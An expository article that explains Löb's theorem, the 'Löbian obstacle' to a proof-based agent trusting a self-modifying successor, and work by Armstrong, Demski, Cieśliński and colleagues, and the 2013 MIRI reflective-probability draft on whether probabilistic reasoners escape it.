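# Probabilistic versions of Löb's theorem and the limits of an agent's trust in itself

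## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

In 1955, the German mathematician Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. A consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if this theory proves S, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves. This limit applies even if everything the theory proves is true.

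Löb's theorem became a topic in AI safety around 2013, in work on machines that modify themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. Before it rewrites its own program or builds a new system to carry on its work, it has to establish that the resulting successor's conclusions are reliable. If the successor reasons exactly as the agent does, the agent has to establish that it can trust itself, that is, treat its own conclusions as a guide to what is true. The theorem rules out the most direct way to justify that trust. Its probabilistic versions come from asking whether the same approach can work for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of requiring proof.

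### The theorem and its proof

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. The theories relevant here have axioms that a computer could recognise. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which is based on the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Every sentence and every proof gets a code number, much as a computer stores a text file as a string of digits, so "n codes a proof of φ" becomes an arithmetical claim about n. The notation □φ means that some such n exists, and therefore that φ is provable in the theory. Since □φ is also a sentence of arithmetic, the theory may or may not prove it.

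Let T be any such theory that includes PA. Löb's theorem is then:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. Hilbert and Bernays formulated them in a 1939 textbook and Löb later simplified them, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic text.

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Distribution: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
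- Necessitation inside the theory: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof of φ has a definite code number. Checking that this number codes a proof of φ is a finite computation, and T proves the results of all finite computations. Distribution holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA is strong enough to formalise this argument. Proving the last condition takes about a dozen pages, because it requires carrying out the argument for necessitation within T itself.

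The remaining ingredient is the diagonal lemma. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) credits it to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the numeral for the code number of ψ. To construct ψ, let β(n) be the formula "F holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the formula with code n". Putting β's own code number into β gives a sentence ψ that, by the definition of β, is equivalent to the claim that F holds of the code of ψ.

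To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that T proves □φ → φ and apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then φ". This gives a sentence S for which T proves each of these lines.

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 4 by distribution again.
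6. □S → □□S, by the third derivability condition.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □S, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The assumption about φ enters only at line 8. Everything before it holds for any sentence φ whatever, true or false.

Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, which the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. We have now derived Santa Claus's existence from the truth of S, which is all that S asserts, so S is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which makes the argument valid. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because T cannot automatically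 infer a sentence from that sentence's provability. That step requires the assumption at line 8, which is available in T for very few sentences.

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It is, because if T proves H ↔ □H, then T proves □H → H, and so T proves H by Löb's theorem. The theorem also limits how far a theory can trust itself. As the philosopher Graham Priest observes in Inference (2021), if the axioms of arithmetic are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true, then every sentence of the form □φ → φ is also true. Yet nearly all of the interesting ones are unprovable. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. A theory that proved the seemingly harmless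 statement that the hypothesis is true if it is provable would, by Löb's theorem, also prove the hypothesis, and so would prove a falsehood.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The consistency of T is the statement ¬□⊥, which in classical logic is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness.

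Critch shows that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length, so it also applies to physical machines, whose memory is bounded. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose a theory proves that, for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. If f grows quickly enough, the theory then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

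Suppose an agent runs the sluice gates of a reservoir. Its program lets it take an action a only after it has proved Safe(a) in the theory T, where Safe(a) is an exact statement such as "after a, the water never rises above the top of the dam". The agent now considers an action h, handing the controls to a faster successor whose program has the same rule and the same theory T. The rule also applies to h, so the agent must first prove Safe(h).

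Part of that proof is easy. By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove for every action b:

if the successor does b, then □Safe(b).

To conclude that the handover is safe, it needs something slightly different:

if the successor does b, then Safe(b).

To trust its successor, the agent needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), the claim that if the successor proves b safe, b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only for those actions b that T already proves safe. The agent could avoid relying on the conditional by proving in advance that everything the successor might do is safe. But the successor was attractive because it would find plans that the agent has no time to find, so the agent gains nothing by handing over to the successor if it has to find them all first.

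One could add the missing conditional, □Safe(b) → Safe(b), to the agent's axioms for every action b. The result depends on which theory □ refers to. If □ means provability in the old theory T, the agent now reasons in a stronger theory than T and can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the agent's new axioms. If □ means provability in the new theory itself, then by Löb's theorem the new theory proves that every action is safe, including opening every gate in a flood.

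In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and Herreshoff introduced this difficulty to AI safety as the Löbian obstacle. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that relies on proof cannot prove the reliability of a successor that uses the same axioms or stronger ones. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which each agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another in turn. The most straightforward formal model of such agents runs into the obstacle at the first repetition.

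The mathematician Nik Weaver took up the problem later that year in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), which separates trust in others from trust in oneself. In its example of "naturalistic trust", a machine M builds an assistant M′ to look for proofs in M's own theory. M is allowed to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. When M′ reports that it has proved A, M can infer only □A, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it can already prove that the check will succeed. "Reflective trust" involves no second machine. If M has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long, M cannot act on the conclusion it foresees.

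The simplest repair is to leave M's theory unchanged and let M act on □A wherever its designers would let it act on A. Weaver grants that this handles both of the cases above, but gives others that it doesn't. M might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. If the theory is sound, A is true either way, but neither permission applies. The designers also can't tell M to ignore every □ when it decides whether to act, because this can turn a true theorem into a false statement. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent, which is a correct statement of Gödel's theorem. Without the provability claims, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

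### Handing over to a weaker theory

The classical fallback relies on the fact that a theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence of the form "if φ is provable in T₀, then φ". Define T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. If PA is sound, so is each theory in the series. An agent that reasons in T₅ can now approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ contains the conditional that was missing in the reservoir example. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃.

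However, each handover uses up a level. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀ can have a line of a hundred successors, the last of which reasons in plain PA and has no weaker theory in the series to hand over to. An agent can start higher, because logicians continue such series past the finite levels into the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The theory at level ω combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the other finite levels. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one, and if it chooses level one million, the line ends after a million further steps. The line ends eventually from any starting level, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

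The fallback also makes each successor a weaker reasoner than its predecessor, whereas an agent usually wants a successor that reasons at least as well as it does. Each successor lacks some of its predecessor's theorems, including the consistency of the successor's own theory, so it cannot establish some safety claims that its predecessor could. Infinite sequences of theories in which each proves the next one reliable exist, but they raise a separate problem, the procrastination paradox.

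A more radical way out is to change the logic. Priest points out that some theories of arithmetic do prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ. These theories are inconsistent, and they use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. They no longer treat modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, as generally valid. This may be acceptable to a philosopher who wants an axiom system to capture all the truths of arithmetic. It is a strange choice for the agent at the reservoir, which could then prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) but would need modus ponens to use it.

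### One instance at a time, or all at once

The sentences "if φ is provable, then φ" form a scheme, with one sentence for each φ. A theory that proves every instance has still not proved the single general statement "everything provable is true". PA cannot even express that statement about itself. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, from the 1930s, shows that no consistent theory of this kind has a formula True(x) for which it proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of its own language. Löb's theorem gives a quick proof. Such a formula would satisfy the three derivability conditions, so the argument above would apply to it. Since the theory would also prove True(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ, it would prove every φ and so be inconsistent.

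The gap between proving each instance and proving the generalisation also appears in arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a theory that infers "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". Weaver shows that no consistent theory T with recognisable axioms that includes PA has this property. Let A(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every A(g) is provable, by the following argument. If g does not code such a proof, a finite computation confirms this, so A(g) is provable. If g does code such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). If T could then infer "for every g, A(g)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

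Weaver's own proposal does achieve a general statement, but about assertibility rather than truth. He adds a predicate "assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification, with axioms that allow the inference from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. The extended theory proves, as a single sentence, that all its own theorems are assertible. It is consistent if the arithmetic it starts from is sound. Adding either the reverse inference or the law of excluded middle for assertibility claims makes the theory affirm a contradiction. A machine built on these lines would act on assertibility, and its designers would have to decide, from outside the theory, that assertibility is a good enough reason to act.

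### Probabilities over sentences

In the discussion so far, a reasoner either proves a sentence or does not. It can instead give every sentence φ a probability P(φ) between 0 and 1. The idea has roots well outside this debate. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) opens with a remark that the logician Haim Gaifman made in 1982 about such functions, and its purpose is to let computer applications represent structured knowledge and uncertainty in one language. In *Uniform Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) consider the outputs of computations that need too many resources to run. A sentence about such an output is already true or false, but a reasoner who cannot run the computation may still have good reason to think it 90 per cent likely to be true.

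An assignment P is coherent, relative to a theory T, if it satisfies two requirements:

- P(φ) = 1 for every sentence φ that T proves.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The familiar rules of probability follow. Since "φ or ¬φ" is a theorem and φ and ¬φ exclude each other, P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ). If T proves φ → ψ, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so their probabilities sum to at most 1 and P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). Sentences that T proves equivalent therefore have the same probability. We can picture a coherent assignment as a probability distribution over all the consistent ways to settle every sentence that T leaves undecided.

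No program can compute a coherent P over PA. If a program could compute one to any desired accuracy, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always choosing one that keeps the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. This would produce a consistent theory with recognisable axioms that includes PA and proves or disproves every sentence of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory.

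The difference between instances and generalisations carries over to probabilities. Suppose that the theory in Weaver's A(g) is PA and that PA is consistent. PA does not prove its own consistency, so PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent. This theory has a consistent extension that settles every sentence. Giving probability 1 to the sentences in the extension and 0 to all others is coherent over PA. This assignment gives probability 1 to every instance of A(g), because PA proves each of them, but probability 0 to "for every g, A(g)". The extension is ω-inconsistent, since it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Coherence alone therefore does not stop a reasoner from being certain of every instance of a principle about its own reliability while rejecting the general statement.

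Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory cannot prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ. The hope that probability would help an agent trust its successor comes partly from the fact that people trust each other without proof. An engineer can use a colleague's calculation if an error is unlikely enough for the purpose. Similarly, an agent that weighs probabilities might be 99.9 per cent confident that what its successor concludes is true, and hand over on that basis. Another reason for hope is that Löb's proof uses rules that always hold for provability, and some of them fail for beliefs that are less than certain.

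Early evidence suggested that self-reference causes fewer problems in probabilistic reasoning. In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from a workshop on logic, probability and reflection. It claimed that a careful formalisation of probabilistic logic "can circumvent many classical paradoxes of self-reference" and described the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. The same year, Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits him with the observation, but adds that he did not use it to give a positive result, that is, conditions under which such agents would approve successors like themselves.

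## Where Löb's proof fails when belief comes in degrees

Armstrong set out his observation in the blog post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), which replaces provability with high probability throughout Löb's argument and checks whether the argument still works. If it did, the Löbian obstacle would remain, and the agent at the reservoir could prove "if my successor gives Safe(b) a probability of at least 0.9, then b is safe" only for actions it could already prove safe.

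Let B_p(φ), or threshold belief, be the sentence "the probability of φ is at least p". Like □φ, it belongs to the system's own language, so the system can prove things about it. The candidate theorem is then:

For every p above 0, if the system proves B_p(φ) → φ, then it proves φ.

Armstrong treats "the system proves φ" and "the system gives φ probability 1" as interchangeable. His companion note, *Logic in the language of probability*, defends this by rewriting classical logic in terms of probability. A sentence A becomes P(A) = 1, the conditional A → B becomes P(B | A) = 1, and modus ponens becomes the inference from these two equations to P(B) = 1. Probability 1 can replace proof in these inferences, but the two are not the same, since a coherent assignment can give probability 1 to "PA is inconsistent". Below, "proves" therefore has its ordinary meaning.

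### The proof with its errors tracked

Löb's proof needs a counterpart for each of the three derivability conditions. Armstrong's versions allow for small errors:

- Necessitation: if the system proves φ, it proves B_q(φ) for every q below 1.
- Distribution: the system proves B_q(φ → ψ) → (B_r(φ) → B_{q+r−1}(ψ)).
- Introspection: the system proves B_r(φ) → B_q(B_{r−δ}(φ)), for every q below 1 and every δ above 0.

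Distribution adds up the possible errors. If a reasoner gives φ → ψ a probability of 0.95 and φ a probability of 0.9, the possible errors are 0.05 and 0.1, so ψ has a probability of at least 0.85. A commenter under the post objected that the probabilities should be multiplied, which would give 0.855. That is correct if 0.95 is the conditional probability of ψ given φ. Armstrong replied that the difference does not matter when the errors can be as small as one likes.

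Introspection lets the system be almost certain about its own probabilities, provided that it understates them slightly. If it gives φ a probability of at least 0.93, it can be 99 per cent sure that it gives φ at least 0.92. The gap δ between the two bounds can be a hundredth or a billionth, but it cannot be zero.

Now assume that the system proves B_0.9(φ) → φ. As in the classical proof, the diagonal lemma supplies a self-referential sentence S, this time one that the system proves equivalent to B_0.92(S) → φ. With losses of 0.01 at each step, the system proves each of these lines:

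1. S → (B_0.92(S) → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. B_0.99(S → (B_0.92(S) → φ)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. B_0.93(S) → B_0.92(B_0.92(S) → φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. B_0.93(S) → (B_0.99(B_0.92(S)) → B_0.91(φ)), from line 3 by distribution again.
5. B_0.93(S) → B_0.99(B_0.92(S)), by introspection.
6. B_0.93(S) → B_0.91(φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. B_0.93(S) → φ, from line 6 and the assumption, because a probability of at least 0.91 is also at least 0.9.

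At this point the classical proof concludes that S is a theorem. Here S is equivalent to B_0.92(S) → φ, but line 7 is B_0.93(S) → φ. If the probability of S is between the two, say 0.925, line 7 does not apply, and the system cannot conclude φ. It therefore has no proof of S, and the argument cannot continue.

The losses from necessitation and distribution don't block the proof, because they lower the confidence in φ only from 0.93 to 0.91, and the assumption requires 0.9. The loss from introspection does block it, because it makes the threshold in line 7 higher than the threshold in S. Choosing another threshold for S moves both thresholds together, so the gap remains. A smaller δ narrows the gap without closing it. Even all the versions of line 7 taken together would cover only probabilities strictly above 0.92, whereas S also covers 0.92 itself. If δ were zero, line 7 would read B_0.92(S)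 → φ, and the system would prove S, then B_0.92(S) by necessitation, and then φ.

The proof fails at an earlier step if every line must use the same threshold. If φ → ψ and φ each have probability 0.9, ψ is guaranteed a probability of only 0.8, so belief at the 0.9 level does not obey distribution. Demski makes this point in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), where he compares the resulting weaker beliefs to the way the probabilistic Löb argument fails. Armstrong's version lets the threshold vary from line to line, which leaves introspection as the one step that no choice of thresholds can repair.

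Strict inequalities seem to avoid the problem. Under the introspection principle in the draft that MIRI announced in 2013, if the probability of a sentence is above r, the system gives probability 1 to the claim that it is above r. This principle is true of the system's probabilities, but the system does not prove it as a theorem, so Löb's argument has to be run from outside the system. A 2014 blog post, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, tried this after discussions at a workshop in Seattle. It takes any sentence θ and a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability above 0, then θ has probability 1". The post derives that this conditional is true of the actual probabilities. The corresponding step in the classical proof would establish L.

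But the conditional is equivalent to "L has probability exactly 0, or θ has probability exactly 1", and the system cannot recognise exact values of its own probabilities. L therefore need not have a high probability. In fact, if θ has a probability below 1, L has probability 0, even though the condition it expresses holds. If "above 0" in L were replaced with "at least" some positive number, the conditional would no longer require an exact value for L's probability. But introspection would then no longer apply to that part of L, and an earlier step of the argument depends on introspection there.

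### A counterexample

The failure of this proof does not show that a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false, and a commenter under Armstrong's post asked whether a different proof might work. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) provides a precedent for provability by showing that Löb's theorem still holds when a weaker variant replaces the third derivability condition, on which the usual proof relies. Introspection is the probabilistic counterpart of that condition.

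Armstrong gives a counterexample. It relies on necessitation and on the system's ability to prove P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1 for every φ. It sets p = 0.9 and takes φ to be the contradiction ⊥.

1. The system proves ¬⊥, because this is a truth of logic.
2. By necessitation, it proves that ¬⊥ has a probability of at least 0.95.
3. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, it proves that ⊥ has a probability of at most 0.05.
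4. It therefore proves that B_0.9(⊥) is false.
5. A false statement implies anything, so it proves B_0.9(⊥) → ⊥.

The last line is the assumption of the candidate theorem, with ⊥ in place of φ. If the theorem were true, the system would prove ⊥, so every consistent system of this kind is a counterexample. The same argument works for any threshold above 0, since the system can prove that the probability of ⊥ is below that threshold. It also works for any other sentence the system can disprove. The two probabilities don't have to sum to exactly 1, as long as the system can prove that their sum is close enough.

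If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1 and one of them is at least 0.95, the other is at most 0.05. The corresponding step fails for provability, since a consistent theory proves □¬⊥ but cannot prove ¬□⊥, which states its own consistency.

The counterexample requires a consistent system that meets these requirements, and commenters under the post asked how anyone knew that one existed. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) later described one, called RKf, in which sentences about probability themselves have probabilities. RKf combines ordinary arithmetic with the usual rules of finite probability, including P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and with an exact form of necessitation, by which RKf proves that φ has probability 1 whenever it proves φ. The paper shows that all of RKf's theorems are true under a suitable interpretation over the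 ordinary natural numbers, so RKf is consistent. Since RKf proves B_0.9(⊥) → ⊥ but does not prove ⊥, it is a counterexample to the candidate theorem.

Gödel's theorem still applies to RKf. RKf proves that ⊥ has probability 0, but to derive its own consistency from this, it would also need to prove that if it proves ⊥, then ⊥ has probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general principle that whatever it proves has probability 1. RKf can only apply that principle to one theorem at a time, after proving it.

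The counterexample also shows that introspection has to be slightly inexact for a reason other than stopping Löb's proof. Exact introspection is inconsistent with the ordinary rules of probability, because it would complete the proof, and a system that also knew that probabilities sum to 1 would then prove ⊥.

### When any positive probability is enough

Armstrong leaves open whether a system that proves "if φ has a probability above 0, then φ" must also prove φ. Under his approximate form of necessitation, the system can prove that ⊥ has a probability below any given positive number, but this does not give a proof that the probability is exactly 0. The counterexample therefore does not work in this case, because it requires the system to refute the claim that ⊥ has a probability above 0.

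He does not regard this as a serious flaw. He argues that in a system that knows its probabilities only approximately, "φ has a probability above 0" is almost always true, so it would be unsurprising if a sentence that follows from it were also true. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* gives an example of how little such a claim can mean. Let G be equivalent to "G has a probability below 1". If G's probability were below 1, introspection for strict inequalities would make the system certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so the probability would be 1, a contradiction. G therefore has probability 1, and ¬G has probability 0. But because the system is certain of G, it is also certain that G's probability is below 1 and hence that ¬G's probability is above 0. It is wrong about this, but the error is too small for it to detect.

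The open case of Löb's theorem also fails, at least for systems with exact necessitation. RKf is such a system, so it proves that ¬⊥ has probability 1 and that ⊥ has probability 0. It therefore refutes "⊥ has a probability above 0", and so proves "if ⊥ has a probability above 0, then ⊥" without proving ⊥. Whether this case fails under Armstrong's weaker conditions matters little for an agent choosing a successor, since nobody would want the agent to treat every sentence with a positive probability as true.

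### Being accurate without being confident

Demski offers an informal explanation of why Löb's theorem could not have carried over. It starts from a version of the theorem that PA can itself prove:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski calls □φ "belief", □φ → φ "reliability", and □(□φ → φ) "trust", meaning belief in one's own reliability. In these terms, the formula means that trust in one's belief about φ implies belief in φ. The converse is trivial, because anyone who has proved φ can also prove that anything, including □φ, implies φ. So for provability, trust and belief are equivalent.

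With probabilities, trust does not imply belief. As Demski points out, a person can think that a belief about φ is very probably very accurate while giving φ a low probability. Let D be the sentence "the nth decimal digit of π is 7", where n is too large for the digit to be computed. A sensible reasoner gives D a probability of about 0.1. If it knows its own probabilities to within a hundredth, it is almost certain that B_0.9(D) is false, and so almost certain that B_0.9(D) → D is true. If trust implied belief here, the reasoner would also have to be almost certain that the digit is 7 and, by the same argument, almost certain that it is 3.

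A proof-based reasoner cannot come to trust itself in this way, because proving that it lacks a belief would amount to proving its own consistency. A probabilistic reasoner, however, can often tell that it assigns a sentence low probability.

In both Armstrong's counterexample and the example of π, the conditional B_0.9(φ) → φ is true or very probable because the reasoner does not believe φ. But the agent at the reservoir needs to trust its successor when the successor does believe that an action is safe and the agent has not worked out the answer for itself. Löb's theorem no longer rules out such trust, but the counterexample gives the agent no reason for it.

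If the successor's probabilities are well calibrated, about one in ten of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.9 will be false. The agent should then expect the conditional B_0.9(φ) → φ to fail for some sentences, so the conditional is not quite the right thing to prove. For certain self-referential sentences, a proof of it would lead to a contradiction. Armstrong concludes that identical probabilistic systems can trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, but in his post he shows only that Löb's theorem does not carry over to threshold belief, and he does not construct an agent with this kind of trust.

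Such an agent would need probabilities that obey the usual rules and that it knows at least approximately. RKf does not supply that knowledge. It has no axiom of introspection, and the interpretation that proves it consistent gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. In 2013, the evidence that such probabilities exist came from the MIRI draft, which gave no way to compute them. A reply under Armstrong's post therefore described his result as being "about a probability system that may not exist".

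## A probability assignment that describes itself almost exactly

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft that MIRI announced in March 2013, proves that there is a coherent probability assignment P that describes its own values correctly to within any margin of error, however small. In his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four co-authors proved that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that worked.

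### From the liar to probabilities

The draft starts from Tarski's theorem, which has a shorter proof than the one that uses Löb's theorem. If a language could define its own truth, the diagonal lemma would give a liar sentence, equivalent to the claim that it is not true. This sentence would be true exactly if it was not true.

*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that arithmetic can define truth for classes of its own sentences of limited logical complexity, but that no formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. Tarski responded with a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below it. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) objects that a similar hierarchy for probability would require a separate notion of belief for each level, whereas in ordinary language we apply one notion to every sentence.

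Another response is to leave some sentences neither true nor false. According to the draft's introduction, two drawbacks are that such a language cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many undefined sentences are ordinary claims about the language itself. The draft gives every sentence a probability instead.

One could also try to ban sentences that mention their own probability. Campbell-Moore argues that this would rule out too much. A language that can express "every theorem has probability 1" has to treat probability as a property of coded sentences, and the diagonal lemma then produces sentences that mention their own probability. Such sentences can also arise in ordinary life. In her example, adapted from Greaves, Alice has an insecure boss who will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, which she can't fake. She will get the promotion if and only if her degree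 of belief that she will get it is below one half. The philosophers Egan and Elga have argued that a rational person in Alice's position would never come to believe this equivalence. That reply fails for a sentence built with the diagonal lemma, because the equivalence is then a theorem of arithmetic.

### Why the interval has to be open

Let T be a consistent theory in a language L that can express arithmetic and the rational numbers. The draft adds one new symbol to L, also written P, and calls the larger language L′. P(φ) is a number, the probability that the assignment gives to φ, while P(⌜φ⌝) is a term of L′, which can appear inside sentences that themselves have probabilities. Coherence doesn't connect the two, so a coherent assignment can give probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1".

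An exact connection would require, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent assignment satisfies the exact principle, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G has a probability below 1". By the exact principle, P(G) is below 1 if and only if P gives probability 1 to "G has a probability below 1". Since the quoted sentence is equivalent to G, P(G) would be below 1 if and only if it equals 1, which is impossible.

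The draft keeps only one direction of the exact principle. Its reflection principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If φ has probability 0.7, for example, P gives probability 1 to the claim that φ's probability lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001. The principle does not require P to give probability 1 to the claim that the value is exactly 0.7, because every open interval around 0.7 contains other numbers. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one of the draft's co-authors called this a modest limitation and said that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers in his code.

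A closed interval includes its endpoints, so a and b could both be 0.7, and P would be certain of its exact value. The rules of probability do not allow such exact introspection. Cieśliński and colleagues show that exactness at probability 1 alone makes their theory RKf inconsistent. They add the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1" and derive a contradiction from a sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not have probability 1".

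Campbell-Moore keeps exact introspection but states it differently: if it is true that φ has probability at least r, then "φ has probability at least r" has probability 1. Here "it is true that" is a truth predicate, which must follow a theory of truth that already handles the liar sentence λ. In one of her constructions, sentences receive intervals instead of single probabilities, and "λ or not λ" is no longer certain. Another keeps the usual rules of probability but produces a transfinite sequence of interpretations, with no obvious way to pick out the correct one. The draft keeps ordinary logic and ordinary probabilities, but its introspection has a small error.

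Some commenters under Yudkowsky's post worried that one direction of the principle achieves very little. One asked what stops P from trivially satisfying it by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b. The answer is that a coherent P cannot be certain of incompatible claims. Suppose P(φ) is below a. By reflection, P is certain that φ's probability is below a, so the threshold belief B_a(φ) has probability 0. It follows that:

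If P(B_a(φ)) > 0, then P(φ) ≥ a.

So if P gives even a one-in-a-million chance to the claim that φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ does have a probability of at least 0.9. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* calls this a strong "anti-Löb" principle. Its author reasoned that if Löb's theorem had a full counterpart for P, this much self-trust should give every sentence a high probability. After checking the proof that such a P exists and finding no mistake, the author concluded that the counterpart must fail.

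The principle makes P reliable about the probabilities it assigns, though those probabilities may still be wrong. It would help the agent at the reservoir predict what a successor with the same P will believe about the dam, but not whether the dam will hold.

### The liar at 0.3

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Let G be this probabilistic liar, so that T proves G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

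- If P(G) were below 0.3, reflection would make P certain that it is below 0.3. P would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain that it is above 0.3. P would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 0.3. By reflection, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that G's probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and likewise for any narrower open interval around 0.3. But G is equivalent to "G has a probability below 0.3", so P also assigns a 30 per cent chance to G's probability being slightly below 0.3. Yudkowsky describes the other 70 per cent as the chance that it is slightly above, although strictly this includes the chance that it is exactly 0.3.

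Closed intervals would rule out this last possibility too. Since P(G) = 0.3 lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 1, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is at least 0.3, and so probability 0 to G.

"Slightly under" is easier to understand if we turn P into a random process that goes through the sentences of L′ in order. Whenever the earlier choices do not settle a sentence, the process adds either the sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that P gives them conditional on those choices. The process settles every sentence consistently, and the chance that it accepts φ is P(φ). Each possible outcome describes a world in which the term P(⌜G⌝) refers to some number.

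In 30 per cent of these worlds, weighted by probability, that number is below 0.3. The difference is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n, because P assigns probability 1 to each of these bounds. Such worlds are non-standard models, which satisfy the axioms of T but contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post showed that the set of standard worlds has probability 0. Let Z be equivalent to "Z has probability 0". If P(Z) were greater than 1/n for some ordinary n, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to Z being false, which would make P(Z) equal to 0. So P(Z) is 0. P then assigns probability 1 to Z being false, and so to Z's probability not being 0. By reflection, P also assigns probability 1 to Z's probability being within 1/n of 0, for every ordinary n. Almost every world therefore contains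 an infinitesimal, which makes it non-standard.

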